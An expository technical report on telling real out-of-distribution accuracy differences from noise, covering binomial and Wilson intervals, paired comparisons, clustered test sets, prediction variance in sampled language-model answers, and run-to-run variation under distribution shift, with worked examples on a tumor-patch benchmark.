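# Noise and missed differences in out-of-distribution accuracy, and how to tell a real effect from them

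## What an out-of-distribution accuracy score estimates

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers that a machine-learning model gives on data that differ systematically from its training data. Researchers measure it because the people who deploy a model rarely control the data it will receive. A tumor detector trained on slides from a few hospitals is used in other hospitals, and a wildlife classifier receives photographs from cameras that did not exist when it was trained. Researchers usually collect a test set from the new source, run the model on it and count the correct answers. When they compare two models, they usually call the one with the higher count more robust. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the count is supposed to estimate and how much it could have varied for reasons unrelated to the quality of the models.

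*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. One widely used example is Camelyon17, which consists of 96-by-96-pixel patches from scans of lymph-node tissue. The model predicts whether a patch contains tumor. The patches come from five hospitals, which probably differ most in how their laboratories stain the tissue. Models trained on patches from some of these hospitals averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the same hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital not in the training data. Half the patches contain tumor, so guessing would yield 50%.

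### Distributions and true accuracy

A distribution specifies how likely each possible example is, where an example is an input together with its right answer. Koh and colleagues treat the training distribution as a blend of sources. Each source $d$, here called an environment, has a distribution $P_d$ of its own, and the blend gives it a weight $q_d$:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d\, P_d$$

A shift is a systematic difference between the training distribution, which is a mixture of environments, and the test distribution. The test set may contain the same environments in different proportions, or it may come from an environment absent from training, such as the test hospital in Camelyon17. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different distribution.

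Both terms can refer to two different numbers. A model $h$ has a true accuracy on a distribution $P$, the probability that it answers a random example correctly, and it has a score on a particular test set of $n$ examples:

$$\text{acc}_P(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[h(x)=y], \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)=y_i\}$$

Nobody observes the number on the left, but Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, points out that it determines how well a network will do on the next batch of data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the distinction to language models by assuming that a benchmark's questions are a random draw from an unseen "super-population". *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, makes the same assumption. The assumption is hard to justify for many language benchmarks,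 since no one could say what the larger population contains. For a hospital, that population is fairly concrete, because it consists of all the patches that its laboratory would produce under its present routine.

A low OOD score can reflect a harder test set as well as damage from the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts wheat heads in photographs of fields. If farmers in the test region sow more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained only on that region would score lower there. They therefore prefer, where the data allow it, to compare the model with one whose training included the test environment, and to score both on the same test data. In Camelyon17 they compared scores on different hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point drop could come from a difference in difficulty. Comparing two models on one shifted test set avoids this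 problem because both classify the same patches.

### Variance, covariance and standard error in one small calculation

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes a case that can be worked by hand. Two models, X and Y, answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. X gets 50 right and Y gets 52.

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, X's mean is 0.5 and every answer lies 0.5 from it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.25, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.5. If the questions are independent draws, the variance of an average over 100 of them is a hundredth of the variance of one, or 0.0025. The square root of that, 0.05, is the standard error, which means that scores on tests of this size typically differ from the true accuracy by about five points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either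 side of the score, here from 40.2% to 59.8%. Over many repetitions of the test, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. A lead of two questions is small compared with this uncertainty, even if each model always gave the same answer to a given question.

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average product of their differences from their own means. Suppose, going beyond Wang's example, that X and Y are both right on 45 questions, so that X alone is right on 5 and Y alone on 7. The covariance is then 0.45 − 0.50 × 0.52 = 0.19. The variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which is about 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.38 = 0.12. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.5 points for Y's lead. If the models were tested on different sets of 100 questions, the covariance would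 be zero and the standard error 7.1 points. A paired comparison, which compares the models example by example on the same test set, is more precise because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels in the difference. Even so, the interval for Y's lead runs from about −5 to +9 points.

Standard deviation and standard error are easy to confuse in published tables. Koh and colleagues report 70.3% accuracy for Camelyon17 and print 6.4 points beside it. The 6.4 is the standard deviation across repeated training runs, which measures how much accuracy varies from run to run. The standard error of the average accuracy is smaller, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows.

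### Noise, bias and sensitivity failure

A standard error covers only one kind of measurement error: noise, the variation between repeated measurements. Another thousand patches from the same hospital would give a different score, and averaging over more patches reduces this variation.

Bias is an error in a constant direction. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines an instrument's bias as the average of its repeated readings minus a reference value. Collecting more data does not reduce bias. If the same careless annotator labels a test set ten times larger, the accuracy score has a narrower confidence interval but the same bias.

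A sensitivity failure is a real difference between models that does not show up in the score. In JCGM's vocabulary, sensitivity is the change in the reading divided by the change in the quantity being measured, and it can depend on that quantity's value. Two tumor detectors of very different quality will both score near 100% if the test patches are easy enough, and they will score the same if they differ only on a kind of tissue that the test set lacks. In medicine, sensitivity also means the share of diseased cases that a test catches. The entry *sensitivity of a measuring system* in IUPAC's reference dictionary for chemists cautions against confusing the two meanings.

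One defect can cause more than one of these faults. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, observes that if a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the test labels is wrong at random, no learning algorithm can get its error rate below $\eta$. With two classes, a model of true accuracy $a$ then has an expected score of

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$$

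With 5% of the labels wrong, a model that is truly 90% accurate scores 86% on average, and one that is 80% accurate scores 77%. The wrong labels bias both scores downward. They also shrink the gap between the models from ten points to nine, which makes the comparison somewhat less sensitive, and their random placement adds some noise.

A null test checks for noise by comparing two samples from the same model, since any difference between them must be noise. A positive control checks sensitivity by introducing a change known to be real and looking for it in the score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a design by Kaplan (2026) that contained both. Neither check would expose a bias that affects every model equally, but such a bias doesn't distort a comparison because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

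### Four meanings of "B is more robust than A"

In an invented example modeled on Camelyon17, a research group compares two recipes, A and B. A recipe is everything that determines training except the random seed: the data, architecture, algorithm and settings. The group trains one model from each recipe, and both models reach 95% accuracy in-distribution. On 1,000 patches from one new hospital, A's model scores 71.0% and B's scores 73.5%. The group writes that B is more robust than A.

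The equal ID scores rule out the explanation that B is the better model everywhere. They also mean that the two models' *effective robustness* (OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that ID accuracy would predict) differs by the same 2.5 points as their OOD scores. But equal ID accuracy is weak evidence of equal OOD accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models with equivalent ID performance can behave very differently under a shift, even when they differ only in their random seed.

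Each of the two scores is a sum of parts. Let $a_{R,E,s}$ be the true accuracy, in environment $E$, of the run that recipe $R$ produces with seed $s$. Let $\bar a_{R,E}$ be its average over seeds, and $\bar a_R$ the average over seeds and environments together. Then

$$\text{score} = \bar a_R + \underbrace{(\bar a_{R,E} - \bar a_R)}_{\text{this environment}} + \underbrace{(a_{R,E,s} - \bar a_{R,E})}_{\text{this run}} + \underbrace{(\text{score} - a_{R,E,s})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

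The equation holds by construction, since everything on the right except the score cancels. It is useful because it shows that the same part of the sum can be noise for one claim and belong to the quantity of interest for another.

Taken most narrowly, the group's sentence is about these two models on this test set, where B classified 735 patches correctly and A 710. If both models always give the same answer to the same image, no part of either score is noise. A language model that samples its answers would add prediction noise, the variation between its answers to the same question. Wang agrees that this is the only noise that counts when one cares about a specific set of questions. His examples are a driving test with published questions and famous open problems in mathematics. The 1,000 patches are different because someone has already labeled them, so nobody needs a model to label them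 again.

If the new hospital has to buy one of the two finished models, it cares about how they will perform on its next patients. Its claim is about these two models in this environment, so sampling error and any prediction noise count as noise. Variation between training seeds does not, because if B's run turned out unusually well, the hospital gets that unusually good model. Dietterich's example of this kind of question is a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company ships one trained classifier and wants the best one it can find.

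He contrasts it with an e-mail program that learns to filter junk from each user's messages. The manufacturer has to choose a learning algorithm, since the classifiers do not exist yet. A research group that recommends recipe B to other people is in the manufacturer's position. Its claim is about these two recipes in this environment, so the quantity of interest is $\bar a_{R,E}$, and both run-to-run variation and sampling error count as noise. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call this the difference between an artifact and the procedure that made it. To allow conclusions about the procedure, they trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds, and they estimate a recipe's accuracy by averaging over both the seeds and the test examples. For standard image benchmarks without a shift, Jordan found that fully trained runs of one recipe hardly differ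 in true accuracy, so the seed would matter little. He also found that this does not hold when training and test distributions differ.

What counts as part of the recipe is partly a choice. Dietterich's null hypothesis averages over random training sets of a fixed size, so variation from the choice of training data also counts as noise. This report, like Jordan, treats the training data as part of the recipe, so a claim about a recipe covers only what these data and settings produce. A claim can also compare a recipe with a single existing model, as in some studies that Sellam and colleagues describe. Those studies use many runs of the recipe, and only the recipe's run-to-run variation has to be accounted for.

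Readers of the group's paper will probably take the sentence in a fourth way, as a claim about these recipes across environments of this kind, that a model trained with B will do better at the next hospital, whichever it is. The quantity of interest is then $\bar a_R$, and the choice of hospital is a source of noise, along with the seed and the patches. Dietterich calls a still broader version, which algorithm will do better on new application domains, perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. There are often few environments from which to estimate $\bar a_R$. The wildlife dataset in *WILDS* covers 323 cameras, but Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, and the invented group has tested its models at one. Averaging over environments "of this kind" also requires defining the kind. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models that withstand artificial image corruptions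 can still fail when the dataset changes, so hospitals with other stains and hospitals with other scanners may not belong to one population.

A and B are tested on the same patches from the same hospital, so whatever makes those hard for both models cancels in the 2.5-point difference. The effects of the two separate seeds don't cancel, and neither does anything about the hospital that happens to suit one recipe better than the other. B classified 25 more patches correctly, based on one run of each recipe at one hospital. How much of that lead would remain with new patches, new seeds or a second hospital?

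## Sampling error in small and clustered test sets

B's lead over A was measured on one set of 1,000 patches. The likely size of the sampling error in each score depends on the number of patches and the model's accuracy. The error in the lead also depends on how often both models fail on the same patches and how much the patches resemble each other.

### The standard error of an accuracy score

Let $p$ be a model's true accuracy at the new hospital, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the average is $p$. A right answer has probability $p$ and lies $1-p$ above the average. A wrong answer has probability $1-p$ and lies $p$ below it. The variance of a single answer is therefore

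$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p)$$

For $n$ independent examples, dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error of the score:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice, researchers put the observed score in place of $p$.

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks to zero at 0% and 100%. When a shift lowers a good model's accuracy, that drop alone therefore makes the measured score less precise. The product is 0.0475 at 95% accuracy and 0.21 at 70%, or 4.4 times as large. On 1,000 patches, the standard error rises from 0.7 to 1.4 points. The group would need about 4,400 patches from the new hospital to measure an accuracy of 70% as precisely as it could measure 95% with 1,000 patches.

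Shifted test sets also tend to be smaller, because someone has to collect and label data from a new source, whereas an in-distribution test set is a slice of data the researchers already have. If the group's in-distribution test set has 10,000 patches, its standard error at 95% accuracy is 0.22 points. The standard error on 1,000 patches from the new hospital is nearly seven times as large, and on 100 patches it would be 4.6 points, or 21 times as large. Almost all the uncertainty in the measured drop from ID to OOD accuracy then comes from the OOD score.

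Errors of this size are easy to mistake for real effects. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that scores on the 100-question versions of GSM-Symbolic, a set of templated school math problems, vary no more than binomial sampling would produce.

### Intervals for small test sets

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score treats scores as normally distributed and computes the standard error from the observed score instead of the true accuracy. Both approximations are poor when the test set is small or the accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

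In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compute confidence intervals for a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions using the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal curve for large samples. Some of the intervals extend below 0% or above 100%. Others have no width, because the estimated variance is zero when a model gets every question right. They also simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn at random between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was also well below 95% on small sets for bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the given questions with replacement.

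That 92.5% is an average over many true accuracies, and coverage at any one of them can be much higher or lower. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage for individual proportions. With 100 examples, the nominal 95% interval covers the true proportion 95.2% of the time if that proportion is 0.106, but 91.1% of the time if it is 0.107. Adding examples can also reduce coverage. For a true proportion of 0.005, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 examples and drops to 79.2% at 592.

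Suppose a model's true error rate is 0.5% and it makes exactly one mistake on the test. With 591 examples, the normal interval for the error rate extends up to 0.5006% and just includes the true rate, but with 592 it ends at 0.4997% and just misses it. About 15% of tests of this size contain exactly one mistake, so adding one example lowers the coverage by about 15 points. Because the number of mistakes is always a whole number, the coverage jumps whenever the edge of one of the possible intervals crosses the true rate.

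Textbooks often permit the normal interval when the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues object that this condition can't be checked, because it depends on the unknown true accuracy, and that meeting it does little to guarantee good coverage. At 50% accuracy and 40 examples, both expected numbers are 20, but the 95% interval contains the true accuracy only 91.9% of the time.

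The Wilson interval avoids the second approximation. It contains every accuracy $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score $\hat p$, where the standard error is the one that $p$ itself implies, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for $p$ gives the two ends, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

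The center of this interval is closer to 50% than the score is, by a lot when $n$ is small and by very little when $n$ is large. The interval stays between 0% and 100%, and it has some width even when the score is perfect.

The Clopper-Pearson interval also avoids the normal curve, using the exact binomial distribution instead. It contains every accuracy for which the probability of scoring at least as high as the observed score and the probability of scoring at least as low are both at least 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy, but the coverage is usually above 95% and the interval wider than necessary.

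| Right answers | Normal interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| 70 of 100 | 61.0% to 79.0% | 60.4% to 78.1% | 60.0% to 78.8% |

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the Wilson interval came close to its nominal coverage at every test set size, as did a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely, and they recommend either. Brown and colleagues had already recommended Wilson for 40 examples or fewer, though its coverage also dips when the true accuracy is very close to 0% or 100%. The choice makes no practical difference for A's 710 right answers out of 1,000, where the normal and Wilson intervals agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. It matters when a new hospital sends only 30 labeled patches, or when researchers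 split a large test set into subgroups and report each one separately.

### Comparing two models on the same examples

Model A's score of 71.0% and model B's score of 73.5% each have a standard error of 1.4 points. If the group had tested the models on separate sets of patches, the two variances would add, and the 2.5-point difference would have a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.4 points.

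The models classified the same patches, however, and the group can compare them patch by patch. Let $d_i$ be 1 if B alone is right on patch $i$, −1 if A alone is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The average of the $d_i$ is the difference between the scores. Let $q_B$ be the share of patches on which B alone is right and $q_A$ the share on which A alone is right. The square of $d_i$ is 1 on every patch where the models disagree, so its average is $q_A + q_B$. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance, and

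$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{q_A + q_B - (q_B - q_A)^2}{n}}$$

If only B is right on 75 patches and only A is right on 50, the variance is 0.125 − 0.025² = 0.124, and the standard error is 1.1 points instead of 2.0. The interval for B's lead runs from 0.3 to 4.7 points, which excludes zero. The 660 patches that both models got right and the 215 that both got wrong affect the standard error only through $n$.

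The sign test, which uses only the disagreements, gives the same result. If neither model were better, each of the 125 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 75 to 50 would occur about 3% of the time. Wang shows that the sign test, the bootstrap and the paired standard error agree closely when there are many disagreements. With only a handful, the exact sign test is safer than the normal interval, however many examples the models agree on. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small test sets, paired normal intervals also contain the true difference less often than their nominal rate.

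A reader who knows only the two published scores cannot do this calculation. Scores of 71.0% and 73.5% are compatible with as few as 25 disagreements, all in B's favor, or as many as 555, so the standard error of the difference could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.4 points. If a paper publishes which examples each model got right, readers can calculate the standard error themselves. In 2024, Miller recommended at least reporting the paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

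### Clustering and the design effect

Both the paired and the unpaired formula require independent examples. Patches from one hospital are rarely independent, because a laboratory cuts many patches from each slide, and those patches come from the same patient and the same staining. If B is more accurate than A on heavily stained tissue, it will do better than A on many patches from a heavily stained slide at once.

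Let each slide contribute $m$ patches, and let $r$ be the correlation between the differences $d_i$ of two patches from the same slide. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single difference. The sum over one slide has $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, which makes

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

If different slides are independent, their variances add up, and the variance of the average over all $n$ patches is

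$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. It is 1 if patches on a slide are uncorrelated and $m$ if they are perfectly correlated, in which case each slide provides as much information as a single patch.

Suppose the group's 1,000 patches come from 20 slides with 50 patches each, and $r$ is 0.05. A correlation that low would be hard to notice by looking at the data, but the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this, which raises it from 1.1 to 2.1 points. The interval for B's lead now runs from −1.6 to 6.6, so the difference is no longer significant. For this comparison, the 1,000 patches give about as much precision as 290 independent ones.

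Labeling more patches from the same slides would barely help. As $m$ grows, the variance approaches $r\sigma^2/k$ for $k$ slides, so with 20 slides the standard error cannot fall below about 1.8 points, even if the group labels every patch. If the same 1,000 patches came from 200 slides, five from each, the design effect would be 1.2 and the standard error would be 1.2 points. B's lead would again be significant, but only narrowly.

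In practice nobody needs to know $r$ in advance. Miller gives a formula that computes the clustered standard error directly from the differences:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference and $c$ runs over the slides. The inner sum adds up how far the difference for each patch on a slide is from $\bar d$. Deviations in opposite directions cancel, but when most of them have the same sign, the total is large and squaring it gives that slide more weight. The same formula works for a single model's score, with right and wrong answers in place of the differences.

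Miller applied it to the scores of Anthropic's models on three language benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns are calculated from his ratios.

| Test set | Questions | Groups | Clustered / simple standard error | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
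| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but it measures a model's accuracy only as precisely as a much smaller test would. These figures are for single scores, and the design effect for the difference between two models can be smaller, because a hard passage lowers both scores and part of that shared drop cancels in the difference. The design effect remains large if the models do badly on different passages.

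### 889 test items from 25 templates

Program-generated test sets are also clustered, and their number of items can be a very poor measure of the amount of evidence. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict what short Lua programs print. He generated the 889 test programs from 25 templates by filling in different arguments. He ran four training series that differed only in random seed, each with three rounds, and compared each round's model with its predecessor on the same items.

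In item-level, one-sided sign tests, the later model was significantly better in all 12 comparisons. The largest p-value was 0.0015, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 15 times in 10,000. Schröder then computed intervals clustered by template. These still showed a clear gain in every series for the first two rounds. In the third round, the two-sided 95% interval excluded zero in only one of the four series, and a one-sided bound excluded it in two.

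In one of those third rounds, the two analyses gave very different results. The new model got 93 items right that its predecessor had got wrong, and 39 wrong that its predecessor had got right, a net gain of 6.1 points. If the items are independent, the standard error is 1.3 points and the p-value is about 1.5 in a million. If the templates are treated as clusters, the published bound implies a standard error of about 3.9 points, so the gain is only about 1.6 standard errors and could plausibly be chance. The design effect is about 9, meaning the 889 items carried roughly as much information as 100 independent ones.

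The disagreement arises because the tests support different claims. Schröder takes the item-level result as evidence that one trained model answers more of these items than another. The counts of 93 and 39 already show this without a p-value, because the models always gave their single most likely answer and a repeated test of the untrained model reproduced its answers exactly. A p-value is useful for a claim about programs outside the test, but it then has to account for new programs that may come from new templates.

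The third round's gains may still be real. Schröder later built a second test with 2,340 items from 78 templates. On that test, the third round added an average of 2.9 points across the four series, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.0 that allowed for variation among both templates and series. This result supports a gain, but much less strongly than a p-value of one in a million suggests. The evidence also comes from a single author at a company, who has not released the second test.

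Clustered standard errors are unreliable, and usually too small, when the test set has few clusters, because the formula has to estimate the variation between clusters from those few. Schröder partly compensates by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.06, the value from Student's t-distribution for 25 clusters. For the group's 20 slides it would be 2.09. Bowyer and colleagues found that, even with clustered standard errors, normal intervals had too little coverage on small test sets, meaning that they contained the true accuracy less often than they should. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model had correct coverage at every size. It gives each cluster its own accuracy and estimates both the overall accuracy and how much the clusters vary around it. The simulated data came from that same model, an advantage it may not have on real slides.

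### Models that sample their answers

For a language model that samples its answers, prediction noise comes on top of the sampling error. Wang separates the two with the law of total variance. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is 1 or 0 according to whether the model answers question $x$ correctly with random draw $\epsilon$, then

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction variance}}$$

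Data variance, called sampling error in the sections above, measures how much accuracy differs from question to question. Prediction variance is the source of prediction noise. It is the variance of repeated answers to the same question, averaged over all questions.

Miller gives a numerical example. Suppose that a model's accuracies on individual questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Their sum is 1/4, which is $p(1-p)$ for a model with 50% accuracy. If researchers ask every question $K$ times and average the scores, the prediction variance shrinks to $1/(6K)$. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the data variance remains.

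Many researchers estimate the noise of a benchmark by running it several times and reporting the standard deviation of the scores. Every run uses the same questions, so this estimate leaves out the data variance. In Miller's example with 1,000 questions, the true standard error is 1.6 points, but the standard deviation across repeated runs would be 1.3. The tumor detectors are the extreme case because they always give the same answer to the same patch. Their standard deviation across runs would be zero, even though the standard error is 1.4 points. Testing several training runs on one test set has the same problem, because their errors on its examples are correlated. Wang points out that the published confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, include only prediction noise.

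He makes the same objection to training curves, which plot a model's score at successive points in training. Two curves that stay apart throughout are weaker evidence than they look, because every point comes from the same questions. If those questions happen to suit one model, they will suit it at every step. Repeated runs are also an inefficient way to measure prediction noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the usual estimate from the variance of the five scores was about 500 times as variable as one based on the variation on each question.

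Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to reduce prediction noise. In his example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its most likely answer, so it is always right on questions it used to get right more than half the time and always wrong on the rest. This removes the prediction variance but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Wang observed much the same on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

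The relevant variances for comparing two models are those of the difference in their scores. Pairing the scores by question reduces the data variance, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. It doesn't change the prediction variance, because the randomness in each model's answer to a question is independent of the other's. Wang computed both variances for more than 100,000 pairs of language models on many benchmarks, using many answers to each question where possible.

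With one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference was usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The prediction noise was usually larger than the paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. It was about a sixth of the prediction part for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were compared on software repair tasks.

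Wang explains the first regularity with a simple model in which question-level accuracies follow a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$. This puts most questions near 0% or 100% and makes data variance and prediction variance both equal to $p(1-p)/2$. An unpaired difference between two models of equal accuracy then has a variance of $2p(1-p)$ per question. If both models find exactly the same questions difficult, pairing removes the data half and leaves $p(1-p)$, the variance of one model's answers. Averaging many answers removes the prediction half instead. Doing both leaves only the variance from real differences between the models' accuracies on individual questions.

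His figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, follow this pattern. They apply to two typical models with about 50% accuracy, and the last column is the difference that would be significant at the 5% level. (The minimum detectable difference is larger, since a true difference of just this size would reach significance only about half the time.)

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Needed for significance |
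|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing requires no extra work if the answers to each question are available, and averaging requires only more computation. Together they let researchers detect a difference about a quarter as large as they otherwise could, without writing new problems.

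The gain may be smaller under a shift. It depends on the models finding the same questions difficult, and two models that agree on familiar data may fail on different parts of an unfamiliar set. The paired data variance would then be larger, and averaging answers would not reduce it. Wang also does not correct for clustering, so his method would underestimate the data noise on a test set like DROP.

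Averaging also changes what counts as a difference. In one of Wang's examples, two models answer each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities of 60% and 61%. With enough answers per question, that one-point lead becomes significant. If each model instead gave its most common answer to each question, both would score 100%.

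## Variation between training runs and why it grows under shift

Two training runs of the same recipe can have similar accuracy in-distribution but very different accuracy under a shift. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training pairs and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of the pretrained BERT. On new MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

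The same 100 models then classified HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests for shortcuts. A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its own words, but "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". On pairs like this one, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, while guessing would yield 50%. Depending on the run, a researcher who trained only one of these models might have reported that BERT ignores word order completely or that it usually takes it into account.

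### Independent changes and shared changes

Keep the test set fixed and let only the seed vary. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run gets example $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong, so that the run's score is the average of the $C_i$ over $N$ examples. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all covariances between its terms, including the covariance of each term with itself, which is its variance. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, use this rule to split the variance of a score into two parts:

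$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\text{Cov}(C_i,C_j) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\text{Var}(C_i)}_{\text{independent part}} + \underbrace{\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i,C_j)}_{\text{covariance part}}$$

If a share $p_i$ of all runs gets example $i$ right, the variance of $C_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most 1/4. The independent part is therefore at most $1/(4N)$, and its standard deviation at most $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. Independent changes alone could produce a standard deviation of 17 points only on a test with eight examples or fewer. HANS has far more pairs of each type, so almost all of the spread McCoy and colleagues measured must come from the covariance part, which means that a run that got one swapped pair right tended to get the others right too.

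The independent part shrinks as the test set grows, but the covariance part does not, and even very weak correlations can make it large. If the average variance per example is 0.1, an average correlation of 0.009 between examples gives the scores a standard deviation of 3 points, however many examples there are. The algebra is the same as for the design effect of a clustered test set, except that here the examples are fixed and the model varies.

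### Estimating the variation in true accuracy

Some of the spread in scores between runs is due to the particular test set, and another test set from the same distribution would favor other runs. Run-to-run variation excludes this luck because it is the spread in true accuracy among runs of the same recipe. Jordan found a way to estimate this variation from a single test set.

True accuracy is an average over the whole distribution, so the independent part of its variance vanishes. Its variance $\sigma^2$ is simply the average covariance between two randomly drawn examples. Let $v$ be the average variance of a single example. A test set of $n$ independently drawn examples has $n^2$ pairs, of which $n$ pair an example with itself and $n(n-1)$ pair two different examples. The expected variance of the score is therefore

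$$\text{E}\big[\text{Var}(\text{score})\big] = \frac{v}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\sigma^2$$

Jordan's estimator solves this equation for $\sigma^2$ and puts measured values in place of expected ones:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\text{Var}(\text{score}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Var}(C_i)\Big)$$

The result equals the average covariance over all pairs of different test examples, but computing it requires only $n$ variances rather than every pairwise covariance. It can be slightly negative, in which case the data provide no evidence that true accuracy varies.

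Suppose the research group with the tumor detectors trains recipe A 20 times, the scores on the 1,000 patches from the new hospital have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the patches is 0.1. The independent part of the variance is then 0.1/1,000, or a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Subtracting this part from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3.2^2-1.0^2}$, or about 3.0 points, in true accuracy.

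The paired standard error from the previous section covers the independent part. It is calculated only from the examples where exactly one of the two models is right, and for two runs of one recipe, this happens on example $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. It misses the covariance part, because one pair of models is not enough to estimate how much their true accuracies would change with new seeds.

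### Measurements with and without a shift

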